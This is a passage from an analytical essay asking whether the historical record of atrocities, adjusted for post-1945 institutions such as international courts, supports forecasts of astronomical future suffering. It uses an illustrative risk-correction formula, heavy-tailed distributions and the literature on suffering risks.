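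### From past atrocities to future suffering

The inference from past to future needs four premises:

1. People with power over others have often made them suffer on a huge scale.
2. Whoever holds power in the future will have similar motives.
3. They will have much more power, and perhaps many more beings to harm.
4. The restraints on them will be no stronger than the restraints on past rulers.

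If all four are true, vast suffering is likely.

The evidence that atrocities are frequent is strong. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on what violent, dogmatic movements might do with advanced technology, counts 116 wars and mass killings since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. That is about one every two years, and together they killed 266 million people.

The evidence about motives is weaker. The same essay reports an online survey in six countries, which asked whether people should create a hell, if none exists, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed and answered related questions consistently, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. But only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the criteria for inclusion, and people who agree with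 an abstract statement may not be willing to act on it.

The third premise depends on technology. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered severely, the victims would outnumber everyone alive today by more than a million to one. Most of these minds would presumably be software, and nobody knows whether software can suffer.

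Institutional learning mainly challenges the fourth premise, which often goes unstated. It could also weaken the second premise if courts and norms change what people want as well as what they dare to do.

### What writers on suffering risks use as evidence

Sotala and Gloor use history to show that technical progress does not guarantee good outcomes. Better ships made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery, and modern farms supply most of the tens of billions of animals that people kill for food each year. They cite Roman gladiator fights as evidence that whole societies have enjoyed cruelty. They treat moral learning as real but reversible, because they accept that most societies now reject cruelty as entertainment but think later ones could accept it again. They do not discuss the institutions created after 1945.

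A writer named West argues that people are mostly "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people would give up factory farming if growing meat from cells became cheaper, just as machines reduced the demand for slaves. This is a reason for optimism, but it also suggests that some past improvement came from cheaper alternatives rather than from learning. Such improvement could reverse if cruelty became cheaper again.

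Althaus and Baumann (2020) draw the inference from past to future most directly in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared traits such as narcissism and sadism, and that similar people could again gain extreme power "if the past is any guide to the future". They acknowledge that historians may notice such traits more readily in leaders who did great harm, which would exaggerate the pattern.

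Althaus and Baumann do allow for institutional learning. They note that societies have already adopted checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy, and that the Second World War may have made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations. They use the first point to judge where further work would help most, but do not calculate how much these institutions lower the risk.

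*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives more weight to learning, in the form of the spread of liberal democracy. It finds that fanatical ideologies were a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, and that democracies were responsible for less than 3% of deaths from mass violence. It judges that fanaticism is much less influential than in the early 1940s, but that democracy has been in decline since about 2004. It does not assess the Genocide Convention or international courts.

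Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) focuses on suffering risks that he considers realistic and avoidable. His favourite precedent is factory farming, and in an interview for Sentientism he asked why it would be crazy to expect something similar on an even larger scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly argues that technological capacity combined with moral indifference can produce a catastrophe. The prevention regime is almost irrelevant to factory farming, because the law on atrocity crimes does not protect farm animals.

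Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates intentional harm from suffering that arises as a side effect of other goals or through natural processes. The record of atrocity prevention is mainly evidence about intentional harm. It provides very little evidence about one of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios, in which an AI system creates vast numbers of software workers that feel pain because pain makes them efficient.

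### A formula for the correction

For intentional harm, a simple formula gives a rough correction:

adjusted risk = base risk × (1 − effect × coverage × survival under AI)

- Base risk is the estimate before any allowance for learning.
- Effect is the fraction by which the regime reduces the risk from actors it can reach.
- Coverage is the share of the base risk that comes from those actors.
- Survival under AI is the fraction of the effect that would remain once those actors had advanced AI.

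| Case | Effect | Coverage | Survival under AI | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | About 5% |
| Optimistic | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | About 38% |

A base risk of 10% would fall to about 9.6% in the pessimistic case and about 6.2% in the optimistic one.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for suffering risks. The closest measurement is Jo and Simmons's estimated 47% reduction in killing for governments that joined the ICC, which selection effects may explain. No study has measured whether the effect would survive advanced AI. For leaders already wanted by a court, the effect could be negative.

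The formula multiplies three fractions, so one low value keeps the correction small. With the pessimistic values for coverage and survival, even a regime that stopped every actor it could reach would lower the risk by only 15%.

### Counting the same effect twice

The discount for the prevention regime's effect assumes a base risk from a world without the regime. The rate of atrocities since 1945 already reflects whatever the regime achieved, so applying the full discount to that rate counts the same effect twice.

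Suppose there would have been 100 units of suffering without the regime. With the optimistic values, the regime prevents 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so the recorded total is 52 units. If advanced AI then weakens the regime so that it prevents only 38%, suffering rises to about 62 units. A forecaster who expects this weakening, and starts from a period when the regime was fully at work, should therefore raise the recorded figure by about 18%. Lowering it by 38% instead would give 32 units, about half the right figure. With the pessimistic values, the recorded figure should go up by about 12%.

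A base rate already reflects some of the institutions' effect if it covers years when they existed. Before 1993 they amounted to little more than the Genocide Convention, so a rate for 1946 to 1992 reflects only a small part of the effect. The data in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* begin in 1800, and nearly two thirds of that period came before 1945. It is reasonable to lower a rate based on those data to account for the institutions, but by less than their full effect, because the rate already reflects some of it.

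### When a few outcomes dominate

Suppose 90% of expected suffering would come from actors beyond the regime's reach, such as a ruler with no rivals, and 10% from everyone else. If the regime halves the risk from everyone else, total expected suffering falls by only 5%. The formula gives the same result, with an effect of 0.5, coverage of 0.1 and full survival. An easy mistake is to measure coverage by counting actors instead of suffering. Someone who used 0.8 because the regime could reach 80% of likely perpetrators would expect a fall of 40%.

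The 90% figure is an assumption. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) suggests treating the amount of future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful actors cooperate and which values prevail. This produces a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The worst tenth of futures then accounts for a share Φ(σ − 1.28) of expected suffering, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

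| σ | Suffering in a future one standard deviation worse than the median | Share of expected suffering in the worst tenth of futures | Fall in the total if institutions halve suffering in all other futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times the median | 39% | 31% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 76% | 12% |
| 2.6 | 13 times | 91% | 5% |

Nobody knows σ, so the correction could be large or trivial. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* concludes that experience with wars, natural disasters and crime gives only moderate support for concentrating on the worst cases. It adds that no single source clearly dominates the suffering that people cause today, since industrial fishing and insect farming may rival factory farming. It recommends spending a significant share of effort, but not all of it, on the worst cases.

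Past killing was fairly concentrated in a few events. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the ten deadliest of its 116 events account for 68% of the deaths. If institutions had prevented half of the other 106, there would have been 46% fewer events but only 16% fewer deaths.

Many of the worst futures, though not necessarily all, would probably involve actors beyond the regime's reach, because causing suffering on that scale takes enormous power. The essay on fanaticism argues that fanatics who controlled just 1% of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering. Other powers might leave them alone because the fanatics were too well defended, because intervention looked like imperialism, or because few people cared about the suffering of digital minds.

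### Perpetrators learn too

Perpetrators, like institutions, learn from past atrocities. They already hide bodies and work through militias they can disown. Althaus and Baumann warn that the most dangerous would-be leaders have enough self-control to conceal their traits, and can lie on the questionnaires psychologists use to detect those traits. Courts may likewise catch careless commanders and leave careful ones in place. If so, an effect measured soon after a court opens may overstate what the court will achieve later.

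If perpetrators find ways around a fifth of the regime's remaining effect every decade, an effect of 0.6 falls to 0.6 × 0.8³, or about 0.31, after 30 years. The optimistic estimate of the reduction in risk then falls from 38% to 20%. But investigators also learn, for example by using satellite images to find burned villages, so the decline is not inevitable, and an estimate that projects learning by only one side will be wrong.

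### Which estimates should change

An estimate of future suffering that counts slavery and the Holocaust as evidence should also count abolition, the spread of democracy and whatever the prevention regime has achieved. Including what powerful people did but not how others responded would be inconsistent. Similarly, a forecast of air travel deaths based on the crash rate of the 1950s would be too high, because investigators have since found the causes of many crashes and airlines have changed their aircraft and training. If the optimistic inputs were right, an estimate that ignored the regime would be 62% too high.

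This criticism applies best to forecasts that use a pre-1945 base rate for killing by ordinary governments and armed groups. It applies much less to forecasts like the Early Warning Project's, which use data since 1960 and so already reflect much of what institutions have achieved.

For estimates of all future suffering, trusting the record too much is a greater danger than trusting it too little. The best evidence that institutions work concerns rebels near UN bases and governments that need foreign help, while the worst outcomes would probably come from actors who don't depend on anyone else. The comparison with air travel also fails if a ruler could use AI to keep power forever, because there might be no one left to apply the lesson. For these estimates, a correction near the pessimistic 5% is more reasonable than one near 38%, and it should apply only to the part of the risk that comes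 from intentional harm.

Even the larger correction would rarely change anyone's priorities. According to *Review of the book* (Rozas, 2023), Baumann's case rests on the risks being non-negligible and on people being able to influence them now, which is a weaker claim than that vast suffering is likely. If an outcome would be a million times worse than any past atrocity, cutting its probability by 38% still leaves an enormous expected loss. The correction matters more to someone choosing between two causes of similar expected value.

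Some people give extra weight to worst cases instead of averaging over all outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so, which call for different corrections. The first is that nobody can assign precise probabilities, so a cautious person should assume the unfavourable ones. That person should base the correction on pessimistic inputs or make no correction at all. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when their probabilities are known. Someone who reasons this way can accept a discount for learning, but should set it separately for each outcome, with almost none for the very worst.
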